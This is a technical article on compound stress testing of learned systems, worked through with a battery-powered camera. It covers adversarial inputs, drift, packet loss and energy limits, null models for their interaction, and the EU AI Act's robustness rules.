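# Compound stress testing of learned systems: adversarial inputs, packet loss, drift and energy limits in combination

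## What the stressors are and how each is tested alone

Compound stress testing exposes a learned system to two or more stressors in the same run. A learned system is a trained model together with the sensors, network, hardware and software around it. A stressor is any condition that can degrade such a system. The four that matter most for devices that work outside a data centre are adversarial inputs, drift, packet loss and energy limits. Separate research communities study them with their own benchmarks, and most of the evidence comes from single-stressor tests, which apply one stressor and keep all other conditions normal.

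### An example system

*An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node* (Moosmann, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) describes a matchbox-sized, battery-powered camera for places that nobody visits for months. The device sleeps most of the time, but a low-power motion sensor stays on and wakes the rest when something moves. The main processor then boots, takes a colour picture, scales it to 256 by 256 pixels and runs a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects and assigns each box to one of 80 classes. If the detector finds an object of interest, the device sends the box over LoRa, a long-range radio with a low data rate. The picture stays on the device. One full cycle takes 452 milliseconds and uses 28.7 millijoules (mJ).

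Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. The score is higher when a detector finds the objects, names them correctly and places the boxes tightly, and lower when it raises false alarms. The camera's network has one million parameters and scores 32.3 on a standard set of everyday photographs at 640 by 640 pixels, but 24.9 at the 256 by 256 pixels the device uses. The right baseline for this camera is therefore 24.9.

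### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within a stated limit, that an optimiser or attacker chooses to cause failure. An attacker targeting the camera might alter the image digitally between the sensor and the detector, or walk past the lens wearing a printed patch. Severity is the size of the permitted change, commonly measured for digital attacks by ε, the largest shift allowed to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice.

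The best-known benchmark of this kind is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which tests image classifiers. It fixes ε at 8/255 for two sets of small images and at 4/255 for the larger ImageNet images. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, so the benchmark estimates it by running four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. Most of the attacks use full knowledge of the model. On the 2021 leaderboard for the CIFAR-10 image set, the best model classified 92.23% of clean images correctly and 66.56% under attack.

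The second number is an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack can lower it. Passing the test therefore shows only that these attacks, at this size, failed. Apart from the attack, the test images resemble the training images, and the test includes no radio link or battery.

Detectors without special defences can do far worse than the leaderboard classifiers. In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), an attack with ten optimisation steps at 8/255 cut the mAP of DETR-R50, a widely used detector, from 42.1 to 0.97. DETR-R50 is a much larger network than the camera's, so the figure does not apply directly to the camera.

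Part of a fall in mAP can also be an artefact of the metric. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that extra or slightly misplaced boxes lower mAP even when the detector still does its job. The disappearance rate may be more useful for a camera that must report an intruder. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines it as the percentage of objects that the detector misses completely after the perturbation.

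### Drift

Drift is a change over time, after training, in the input data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Snow on the ground or dust on the lens changes the camera's images. If the site's owner decides to count cargo bikes as vehicles, the correct answers change for the same images. Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Position Paper*, treat drift as normal for any small device in long service, with illumination, weather and ageing sensors as typical causes.

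The severity of drift is how far the new data is from the training data, but researchers have no agreed unit for it comparable to ε for adversarial inputs. They use the time since training, a statistical distance between old and new data, or the grade of an artificial corruption. For its corruption leaderboards, RobustBench degrades ordinary test images in ways that could occur naturally, with no attacker choosing the corruption, and averages a model's accuracy over all corruption types and grades of severity. Other drift tests use real data from a later date or another place.

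A pass therefore means acceptable average performance over a chosen set of random or natural changes. Pittorino and Roveri argue that failures in the field cluster in short episodes, such as a spell of low light or a lost connection, and that a long-run average hides them. They present no measurements of their own, but their argument fits what is known about the camera. Moosmann and colleagues had people walk past the motion sensor ten times at each distance. Indoors, in front of a window, the sensor detected them every time out to 13 metres. Outdoors under cloud, it detected them every time only out to 2 metres, and never at 4. The motion sensor is not a trained model, but it controls whether the trained model gets a picture, and an average over the two sites would not describe either one.

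### Packet loss

Packet loss is the fraction of network messages that never arrive. Late messages often have the same effect as lost ones. For example, if a guard must react within five seconds, an alert that takes a minute arrives too late to help. Describing severity requires both the loss rate and the burst length, which is how many messages in a row go missing.

A simple model with two states shows why the rate alone is not enough. In the good state every message arrives, and in the bad state none does. Before each message the link moves from good to bad with probability *p*, and from bad to good with probability *r*. Over a long period,

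$$\text{loss rate}=\frac{p}{p+r},\qquad \text{mean burst length}=\frac{1}{r}.$$

Suppose the camera sends 1,728 reports a day, one every 50 seconds, and the link loses 10% of them, or about 173. If the losses are independent, they nearly always come singly, and the next report fills the gap. If they come in bursts averaging ten reports, there are about 17 outages a day, and each leaves the site unwatched for about eight minutes on average.

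To test for packet loss, engineers put a network emulator between sender and receiver. The emulator drops a set share of messages and delays others, and the engineers count how many arrive before the deadline. The application passes if it keeps working at that loss rate, burst length and delay. Messages count whether or not the detections in them are correct, because the emulator treats all payloads alike. Pittorino and Roveri propose a broader benchmark, in which a device receives a long test stream with injected packet loss, sensor faults and component failures and has to work out which of these caused a drop in performance. So far the benchmark is only a design, with no results.

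Reliability also takes more energy on the sending side. Moosmann and colleagues measured a LoRa transmission at 0.98 milliseconds without an acknowledgement and 99.2 milliseconds with one. At the currents they report and a 3.7-volt battery, that works out to roughly 0.04 mJ without an acknowledgement and 6 mJ with one.

### Energy limits

An energy limit caps the energy a device may use, which also restricts computation, transmission and sensing. It is usually measured in joules per inference, which covers one run of the model (8.8 mJ for the camera), or joules per mission, which covers everything until the battery dies. The camera's battery holds 6.66 kilojoules. When motion wakes the camera 1,728 times a day, which Moosmann and colleagues describe as 1% activity, it uses 3.07 joules an hour and the battery lasts 90 days. Doubling the wake-ups would add about 2 joules an hour and drain the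 battery in roughly 54 days.

Energy figures per inference are hard to compare because they depend on which components are measured. *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) reports 9.2 mJ per inference for a small detector with one camera, 17.97 mJ for the same detector with another camera, and about 64 mJ for a different detector. All three figures exclude the rest of the development board. The camera itself uses 8.8 mJ for inference, less than a third of the 28.7 mJ it uses per cycle, and most of the rest goes to booting and taking the picture.

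A device passes if it does its job within its energy budget, on ordinary inputs and with a working link. Studies often assume those last two conditions without comment. *A Multi-Modal IoT Node for Energy-Efficient Environmental Monitoring with Edge AI Processing* (2025) estimates that a device that detects people locally, taking one picture every two seconds, runs for over 40 days on a charge, compared with 24 days for one that transmits raw images. The estimate assumes maximum throughput on the Bluetooth link. Having to resend lost messages would shorten both lifetimes, probably the second more, since that device sends far more data. The estimate also assumes benign inputs, but an attacker can craft inputs to waste energy.

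### Worst cases, chances and budgets

The four tests produce numbers of different kinds. An adversarial score describes the worst case. For a model $f$, test inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right],$$

so an input counts as a success only if no permitted change $\delta$ breaks it. A score under packet loss or natural drift replaces the minimum with an average over random draws. More computing power lowers an adversarial score, because the search goes deeper, whereas more runs of a random test merely narrow the error bars. Energy is neither of these. It is a constraint, $\sum_t e_t\le B$, where $e_t$ is the energy spent at step $t$ and $B$ is the budget, and the device either stays under it or stops.

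Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) directly compared worst-case and random changes in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*. They applied four attacks and two kinds of random noise to the same detector, a modified Faster R-CNN, using the same photographs and the same strength scale, from 0.25 to 16. Up to strength 2, the noise did no harm, while the attacks already cut precision substantially. From strength 4 upwards, the attacks pushed precision close to zero, and the noise began to do harm. Passing a noise test at strength 2 is therefore very weak evidence that a detector would withstand an attack of the same strength.

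The kind of score that applies depends on who or what controls the stressor. Packet loss from weather or congestion is random, but a jammer who blocks packets just as an intruder appears makes it a worst-case stressor. A test at 10% random loss does not cover that case.

### Why engineers test one stressor at a time

The obvious reason to test stressors one at a time is that testing combinations takes much more computation. With four stressors at five levels each, counting "absent" as a level, testing them singly takes 17 settings, including the undisturbed one. Testing every combination takes 625, and each setting that includes an attack needs a new search for every test image.

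Testing each stressor alone also makes faults easier to diagnose. If the camera fails in a single-stressor test, the engineer knows where to look. Pittorino and Roveri describe how diagnosis quickly becomes harder when causes overlap, because several quite different hidden changes can explain the same drop in performance, and a repair alters the data that would have helped to find the fault.

Testing stressors alone also makes results easier to compare. Croce and colleagues built their benchmark because published defences, each evaluated in its own way, repeatedly appeared stronger than they were. They fixed the limits and the set of attacks so that they could compare more than 120 evaluations on the same basis. This narrowed the benchmark's scope, since they excluded, among others, models with random components, for which no standard attack was reliable. Adding a packet loss rate and an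 energy cap would have required the field to agree on those values too.

For these reasons, single-stressor tests remain the sensible place to start. But even if a system passes each one, using those results to predict how it will handle the stressors together requires a null model, a rule for what to expect if the stressors do not interact.

Hardware engineers have long tested stressors in combination. MIL-STD-810, the US military's standard for environmental tests, includes a method that applies temperature, humidity, vibration and altitude together. A rubber mount that damps vibration at room temperature can stiffen in the cold, so a device may pass separate cold and vibration tests but break when exposed to both at once. However, climate chamber tests don't involve a search for the input most likely to cause failure, and hardware practice offers no ready-made way to include an adversary.

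### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law draws a similar line between accidents and attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI in medical devices. A camera that counts deer would fall outside it. Paragraph 4, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise within the system or in its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand unauthorised outsiders who try to change how they are used, what they output or how well they work, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks to address "where appropriate".

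Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. On that reading, drift and ordinary packet loss belong under paragraph 4 and adversarial inputs under paragraph 5. A flat battery would presumably count as a fault, though the article does not mention energy. They also note that the duties apply to whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly tests models, so a detector's robust accuracy would address only part of what the law requires. Neither paragraph mentions an attack during a fault, but paragraph 1 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, which a regulator could read as covering the two together.

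None of this binds providers yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 15, but it lets the Commission limit how the article applies to some products where other EU law gives equal protection. Technical standards are meant to turn the article into concrete requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

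## Why separate test results do not determine the combined result

Suppose the battery-powered camera passes all four single-stressor tests. Its owner still cannot tell how often it will work when an attack, drift, packet loss and a low battery coincide, because no test combined two stressors and the four scores do not show whether the stressors cause failures on the same test cases or different ones. A null model replaces this missing information with an assumption.

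### Four null models

Suppose we run each of $N$ test cases under each stressor separately. Let $Y_a(x)$ be 1 if case $x$ succeeds under stressor $a$ and 0 if it fails. Let $S_a$ be the share of cases that succeed under stressor $a$, and $S_0$ the share under normal conditions.

| Null model | Predicted success under all stressors | Fits when the stressors defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Added losses | $S_0-\sum_a (S_0-S_a)$ | different cases |
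| Multiplied success rates | $S_0\prod_a (S_a/S_0)$ | cases unrelated to each other |
| Weakest single result | $\min_a S_a$ | the same cases |
| Share surviving every stressor alone | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\prod_a Y_a(x)$ | any mix of cases |

Much of this theory comes from ecology, where researchers ask how warming, pollution and other pressures combine. *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* (Madge Pimentel, Albini and colleagues, 2025) links the choice of null model to which species or individuals each stressor harms. Losses add if the species that warming kills are the ones that tolerate salt. Survival rates multiply if the two sensitivities are unrelated, and combined survival equals the lower of the two rates if the same species are sensitive to both. The same rules can be applied to a learned system by treating test cases as species and success as survival. The multiplication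 has to use success rates, because multiplying losses of 19% and 27% would give a combined loss of 5%, which is smaller than either loss alone.

To calculate the share that survives every stressor alone, a tester needs matched results, with the same cases in every test. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, built a benchmark for simulated robot arms around this quantity. They define

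$$S_{\text{indep}}=\prod_a S_a,\qquad S_{\text{conj}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\prod_a Y_a(x),\qquad S_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x Y_{\text{sim}}(x),$$

where $Y_{\text{sim}}(x)$ is the outcome when all the stressors act in one run, at the same values as in the single runs. The gap between the measured result and the independence prediction then splits exactly:

$$S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{indep}}=(S_{\text{conj}}-S_{\text{indep}})+(S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{conj}}).$$

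The difference $S_{\text{conj}}-S_{\text{indep}}$ reflects how much the cases that fail under each stressor overlap, and matched single-stressor tests are enough to calculate it. Calculating $S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{conj}}$ requires the combined run, because this difference reflects what changes when the stressors act together.

$S_{\text{indep}}$ is misleading when a system sometimes fails even under normal conditions. Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of cases and four stressors have no effect on it. $S_{\text{conj}}$ is 90%, but $S_{\text{indep}}$ is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the overlap term shows 24 points, none of which the stressors caused. Dividing by $S_0$, as in the table, removes this error. So does counting only the cases that succeed under normal conditions.

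### Four stressors that each leave 95% success

Run 1,000 cases that all succeed under normal conditions, and let each of four stressors alone make 50 of them fail. If the failures are independent, 0.95⁴ of the cases, or 81.5%, survive all four separate tests. If each stressor defeats a different 50, then 200 cases fail somewhere and 80% survive. If all four defeat the same 50, 95% survive. For $k$ stressors the general limits are

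$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_a S_a-(k-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ S_{\text{conj}}\ \le\ \min_a S_a.$$

These limits apply to cases that survive four separate runs, not to $S_{\text{sim}}$, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. If each stressor also uses 30% of the device's energy reserve, four together need 120% and every case fails. At the other extreme, a dark scene and an over-bright camera setting can each spoil a picture on their own but produce a normal one together.

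Even a correct prediction can mislead. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases survive all four separate tests and 815 succeed in the combined run. $S_{\text{sim}}$ matches $S_{\text{indep}}$, so a tester who compares only the totals will conclude that the stressors do not interact. But the split is 8.5 − 8.5 points, and at least 85 cases failed only because the stressors coincided. These are emergent failures. There may also be compensated successes, cases that fail under some stressor alone but succeed in the combined run, and

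$$S_{\text{sim}}-S_{\text{conj}}=\text{compensated-success rate}-\text{emergent-failure rate}.$$

In 1,000 cases, a difference of −8.5 points could mean 85 emergent failures and no compensated successes, or 150 and 65. In one of Sawada and Kasahara's conditions, the two rates differed by no more than a quarter of a point, although 27% of the cases changed outcome.

Chance can produce both kinds of change in a system that behaves differently on identical reruns. Suppose every run has a 95% probability of success, whatever the conditions. About 81.5% of cases will succeed in all four separate runs and 95% will succeed in the one combined run, so $S_{\text{sim}}$ will exceed $S_{\text{conj}}$ by 13.5 points even without interaction. Sawada and Kasahara repeated their evaluation with a new random seed for the three robot controllers that act partly at random, and the rates barely changed. This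 suggests that sampling error is small, but rates due to pure chance would also have stayed the same. Running each case several times under each condition would separate chance from interaction.

### How the choice of null model changes the verdict

In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) tested a simulated two-legged robot. In one setting, hiding some of its sensor readings reduced its performance by 19%, and changing its physical response reduced it by 27%. Adding the losses predicts a combined loss of 46%. Multiplying the remaining fractions of performance, 0.81 × 0.73, predicts a loss of about 41%. A measured loss of 43% would therefore be smaller than addition predicts but larger than multiplication predicts.

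Banerjee and Goan describe 46% both as the additive prediction and as the expectation under independence, which is really 41%. They measured a 77% loss, so this error does not affect their verdict, but a different null model would. Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, compared five null models. One of them, Stressor Addition, assumes that every individual has a fixed general tolerance and that each stressor uses up part of it. For stressors that kill 30% and 11% of a population alone, the five models predict joint mortality from 30% to 78%, and Stressor Addition gives the highest figure. Applied to Banerjee and Goan's separate losses of 19% and 27%, the same formula predicts a joint loss of about 85%, which is more than the 77% they measured.

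By that standard, the robot did slightly better than expected. I would not push the comparison far, because the tolerance curve comes from ecology and describes death rates, not robot performance. But a shared reserve alone can make the combined loss from two stressors exceed the sum of their separate losses.

Whether two factors appear to interact depends on the null model in other fields too. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Pharmacologists faced the same problem with drug combinations, and a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed that anyone claiming synergy should name the null model, Bliss or Loewe (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015, *What is synergy?*). Bliss independence multiplies survival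 rates and suits drugs with different targets, according to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, while Loewe additivity suits drugs with the same target. By analogy, multiplication is a reasonable start for a blurred lens and a lossy radio link, which affect different parts of the camera. Darkness and an adversarial perturbation both affect the picture, so a null model with a shared reserve makes more sense.

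### How stressors interact

The simplest mechanism is a shared safety margin. Suppose an image lies at distance 1.0 from the nearest image that the detector gets wrong, and two shifts each move it 0.6 towards that error. The detector tolerates either shift alone but fails when both move the image 1.2. All four null models in the table predict no loss for the combination. If the shifts were at right angles, the total movement would be only 0.85 and the detector would still succeed.

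Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put this picture into a formula. For a linear classifier, the distance $d$ to the nearest error follows from the error rate $\mu$ under random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. An attack of size 0.15 fails on its own, but it leaves a margin of only 0.08, and the same noise then causes errors about 20% of the time. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks roughly follow the linear formula.

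Stressors can interact even when neither is adversarial. An image classifier scored 57% on images with heavy noise, but 10% when those images were also compressed as JPEGs, a change that people can barely see. Without added noise, the same classifier averaged 64% over five grades of JPEG compression, so compression alone does not explain the drop.

A stressor can also remove the feedback that would have corrected another fault. Consider a program that tracks the tilt of a balancing robot from sensor messages. Each message corrects the estimate, and each lost message lets the error grow by a factor $\lambda$. If the link loses messages independently with probability $q$, the chance of an outage shrinks as $q^k$ with its length $k$, while the squared error grows as $\lambda^{2k}$. The average squared error stays finite only if

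$$q\lambda^2<1.$$

Mo and Sinopoli (2010) proved the equivalent condition for a broad class of linear systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. With $\lambda=1.2$ and 40% packet loss, the product of $\lambda^2$ and the loss rate is 0.58, which is below the threshold of 1, so the program's average squared error stays bounded. If drift in the robot's mechanics raises $\lambda$ to 2, the error still stays bounded as long as every message arrives. With both stressors, the product is 1.6 and the error grows without limit. Their result is for the Kalman filter, which is optimal under their assumptions, so replacing it with a learned estimator would not help.

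The result still depends on how error is measured. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the average error and the average squared error have different thresholds. In this example, the average error requires only $q\lambda<1$, which holds because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

Redundancy can disappear in the same way. The camera can lose one report without much harm if the next follows 50 seconds later. If a low battery forces it to report once an hour, one lost message leaves the site unwatched for an hour.

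Some defences fail because another stressor takes the resource they need. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. It can then certify a radius within which no perturbation changes the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) points out that the number of copies caps this radius, even if every copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence the cap for $n$ copies is

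$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl(0.001^{1/n}\bigr),$$

which gives about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000, 1.5σ for 100 and practically nothing for ten. A device that must save energy may have to stop at ten. Moderate cuts cost less: Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%. Losing the certificate also does not mean that an attack will succeed, only that the defence no longer rules it out.

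A symptom can also have several possible causes. Suppose a controller orders a robot to drive 10 centimetres and the position sensor reads 8. The wheels may have slipped, in which case the robot should drive further, or the sensor may be reading low, in which case it should stay put. When both may be faulty, the controller cannot separate the two errors from one reading, and correcting for the wrong one adds a new error. Banerjee and Goan give a similar example with a loose wheel, and suggest that delayed actions make the problem worse because they reduce the feedback needed to tell the causes apart.

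One stressor can also weaken another. If an attacker must alter three consecutive video frames to hide an intruder, and the link independently loses 10% of frames, all three altered frames arrive only 73% of the time. Radio conditions can have a similar effect. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver fooled the classifier there, but not a classifier at another receiver with a different channel.

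### Resisting any one perturbation and resisting several at once

Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of permitted changes to an input, such as small rotations and small pixel changes. A system resists their union if no single change from either set defeats it. It resists their composition if no change $a$ from $A$ followed by a change $b$ from $B$ defeats it. For one input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the scores are

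$$\min_{t\in A\cup B}\mathbf{1}[f(t(x))=y]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{a\in A,\;b\in B}\mathbf{1}[f(b(a(x)))=y].$$

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images to resist either of two attacks, one that changes pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. The network classified 84.72% of clean images correctly, 50.66% under the pixel attack and 77.39% under the rotation attack. Its accuracy was 49.86% when the attacker could use either attack on each image (the union) and 14.25% when both were applied to the same image (the composition).

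The union score is the share of images that survive each attack separately, so it plays the part of $S_{\text{conj}}$. $S_{\text{indep}}$ is 0.5066 × 0.7739, or 39.2%, and the split is

$$14.3-39.2\approx(49.9-39.2)+(14.3-49.9).$$

The overlap raised the expected score by about 11 points, and the composition lowered it by about 36. The true score may be lower still, because the composed attack tried pixel changes only on the rotation that looked worst. Training can narrow the gap, as a network trained alternately on single and composed attacks scored 35.33% against the composition.

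An attacker who can combine changes can also leave one out. If the search is exhaustive, compensated successes are therefore impossible, and $S_{\text{conj}}$ is an upper bound on $S_{\text{sim}}$. This does not hold for stressors the attacker cannot switch off, such as weather.

Under some conditions, resisting the union is enough. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied an attacker with a shared budget, who spends a fraction $\beta$ on one kind of pixel change and the remaining $1-\beta$ on another. If the two kinds can use up at most $m_1$ and $m_2$ of a linear classifier's margin, the mixture uses at most

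$$\beta m_1+(1-\beta)m_2\le\max(m_1,m_2),$$

so it is no stronger than the better of the two attacks. With $m_1=m_2=0.6$ the mixture uses 0.6 of the margin. An attacker with both budgets in full could use 1.2. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that sharing a budget between pixel changes and rotations can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier.

### Attacks computed on the normal or the degraded system

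A tester who combines an attack with another stressor must decide which version of the system to use when searching for the attack. Let $f$ be the normal system and $g$ the degraded one. In a prepared attack, the tester searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that defeats $f$, then applies it to $g$. In a recomputed attack, the tester searches on $g$ directly. If the search is exhaustive, accuracy on $g$ can't be higher under the recomputed attack than under the prepared one, because the search on $g$ includes $\delta$.

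The effect of this difference varies. Many small devices save energy with quantised models, which store numbers with fewer bits. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that patches computed on a 32-bit model remained effective on 8-, 4- and 2-bit versions. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) is harder to interpret because it reports both that attacks built on a copy of a quantised model worked equally well on quantised and full-precision models, and that they were less effective at full precision. The radio attack described above did not carry over to a different channel.

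A prepared attack that fails is therefore weak evidence that the degraded system is safe. Researchers once proposed JPEG compression and several other ways of cleaning the input as defences. Ford and colleagues list them among methods that later work showed did not improve adversarial robustness, because they made errors harder for standard searches to find without removing them. The prepared attack is still the realistic test if the attacker cannot know about the degradation, for instance if a patch was printed weeks before it snowed.

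### Floor and ceiling effects

Success rates cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and these limits can make it look as if stressors interact when they don't, or hide a real interaction. If two stressors cause losses of 55% and 50% separately, those losses add up to 105%. The measured combined loss must be smaller, but Madge Pimentel and colleagues note that this shortfall does not imply that the stressors interact.

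Once a score reaches its minimum, it cannot show further harm. An undefended network in Rowe and colleagues' experiment scored 0% under the pixel attack alone, so adding a rotation could not lower the score. Rates computed case by case have similar limits. The emergent-failure rate cannot exceed $S_{\text{conj}}$, and the compensated-success rate cannot exceed $S_{\text{sim}}$. If either limit is close to zero, the corresponding rate must also be small, so it is weak evidence about how the stresses interact.

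A system scores 100% both under a stressor that uses 0.6 of its margin and under one that uses none. Only testing at a higher severity or measuring the remaining margin directly reveals the difference.

### When separate tests are enough

If a detector cannot detect people in the dark, its owner can reject it for night use without testing darkness together with packet loss. When one stressor alone causes failure, combined tests are unnecessary until someone fixes that weakness. An infrared lamp might restore detection at night, but it would also drain the battery, so darkness and the energy limit would then be worth testing together.

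Separate tests can also suffice when effects are known to add. Energy use is the clearest case, since joules add exactly. The tester has to add the physical quantities before converting the result to success or failure. If two extra loads each use 60% of the spare energy, the system passes with either load but fails with both. Adding the energy use gives 120%, which predicts the failure, while adding the two observed losses gives zero, which does not. The same method works for two shifts in the same direction if the tester has tried one of them at twice its usual severity. The method requires a common unit and single-stressor tests at several severities.

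Some evidence suggests that combined results differ greatly from what separate tests would predict in only a minority of cases. Banerjee and Goan found a meaningful super-additive loss in only about 13% of 120 configurations. In ecology, Dey and Koops found in simulations that the strength of the individual stressors best predicted the joint effect under the null models. But in their reanalysis of 121 experiments on animals and plants, only 54% of the joint effects fell within the range predicted by the five null models. That range was often wide in the simulations, and no single null model always gave the most cautious prediction.

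An engineer cannot tell from a low rate of surprises which combinations will produce them. Checking a combination often takes little extra testing. If matched results for six stressors are already available, a seventh run per case with all six stressors applied together measures $S_{\text{sim}}$ at those severities. Finding out which of the six caused an emergent failure takes further runs with smaller combinations.

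## How a compound scenario is designed

A tester who runs several stressors together has to decide which ones to use, how strong to make them, where each enters the system and when it starts. The tester begins with the claim under test, because most of these decisions follow from it.

### Stating the claim

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to write down a hypothesis that the results could contradict before running anything. "The camera is robust" is too vague to test. A testable hypothesis would be that at dusk in snow, with 30% packet loss and half the usual energy, the camera reports at least 70% of the people who cross the site within 30 seconds, even if they wear a printed patch.

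A claim about how a system performs under a particular combination of stressors can be tested under that combination alone. To test a claim about interaction, for instance that the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, the tester needs the undisturbed condition, each stressor alone and the combination, as well as a named null model.

### Choosing stressors that can coincide

Stressors with a common cause are natural candidates for combining in one scenario. A cold front can cover the ground with snow, reduce the charge the battery delivers and leave ice on the antenna. Suppose that snow, a weak battery and heavy packet loss each occur on 5% of nights. If they were independent, all three would coincide on about one night in 8,000, or once in 22 years. If the same cold fronts cause all three, they could coincide on up to 5% of nights, about 18 a year. Designers can check field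 logs to see which figure is closer. An attacker can also wait for such a night, in which case the chance of a coincidence matters little.

The choice of stressors also limits what the test can find. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, point out that a test may never reveal faults that depend on factors or settings the tester left out. Testers can find candidate stressors by listing the designers' assumptions. The camera's designers presumably assumed that pictures would resemble the training pictures, that reports would get through, that the battery could power a full cycle and that nobody would tamper with the scene. Each of the four stressors breaks one of these assumptions.

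### Putting severities on comparable scales

Patch width, packet loss and energy limits are measured in different units, so the tester has to define "moderate" in a way that applies to all of them. The tester can match effects by raising each stressor alone in a pilot study until success falls by, say, five points for "moderate" and ten for "severe". This keeps one stressor from dominating the others, but the levels then depend on the system, and a sturdier camera would face a harsher test. Alternatively, the tester can match frequencies, for example by using the packet loss that the site exceeds one night in ten for "moderate" and one night in a hundred for "severe". These levels are the same for every camera, but attacks have no natural frequency, so their levels have to be based on what an attacker could plausibly carry or compute.

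Adding up grades from different scales does not give a meaningful total. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) combined natural image changes such as blur and brightness, each graded from 0 to 5, and measured how far the results were from ordinary images. Two versions of one picture both had grades summing to 10, but the one with four changes had a distance of 0.043 and was probably still a valid test image, while the one with three changes had a distance of 0.088 and probably was not.

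For the camera, a tester might choose these illustrative levels:

| Stressor | Absent | Moderate | Severe | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | plain clothing | patch 20 cm wide | patch 40 cm wide | scene |
| Drift | daylight, bare ground | daylight, snow | dusk, snow | scene |
| Packet loss | 0% | 10% | 30% | radio link |
| Energy limit | 3.1 J an hour | 2.0 J an hour | 1.5 J an hour | power supply |

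Moosmann and colleagues' measurements imply that the camera uses about 1 joule an hour when idle, plus 28.7 mJ per wake-up cycle. The three energy levels therefore allow about 73, 35 and 17 wake-ups an hour.

### Choosing where each stressor enters

A tester can inject a stressor at the sensor, in a message, inside the model, at an actuator such as a motor, or at the power supply. A stressor injected late in the chain skips everything before it. For example, the image of an adversarial patch worn by a person passes through falling snow, the lens and scaling to 256 by 256 pixels. Pasting the patch into the scaled image skips all three, so the patch may look more dangerous than it is.

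Injecting a fault in the wrong place can hide an interaction. For example, packet loss can drain the battery of a camera that waits for acknowledgements, because the camera resends lost reports and uses energy on each attempt. A test can show this if the radio link itself loses the reports, but not if the tester deletes them from a log after the run, because the deletion doesn't trigger any resending.

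The order in which changes are applied can also matter. Snow falling in front of a patch produces a different picture from a patch pasted over snow. Arif and colleagues count 216 tests for three image changes at six levels each, but 916 if every order counts as a separate test. The tester needs only one order when physics determines it, as it does for the patch and the snow.

### Simultaneous, staggered and repeated onset

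If all the stressors start at once, the test shows whether a healthy system can cope with the combination. If they start at different times, the earlier stressor has already changed the system when the later one begins. For example, if the camera's battery runs low first, the camera may already have switched to hourly reports when the radio fails. If the radio fails first, the camera may use up energy on repeated transmissions and enter its low-power mode sooner. Both sequences end with the same two stressors present, but with different energy reserves and settings in the camera.

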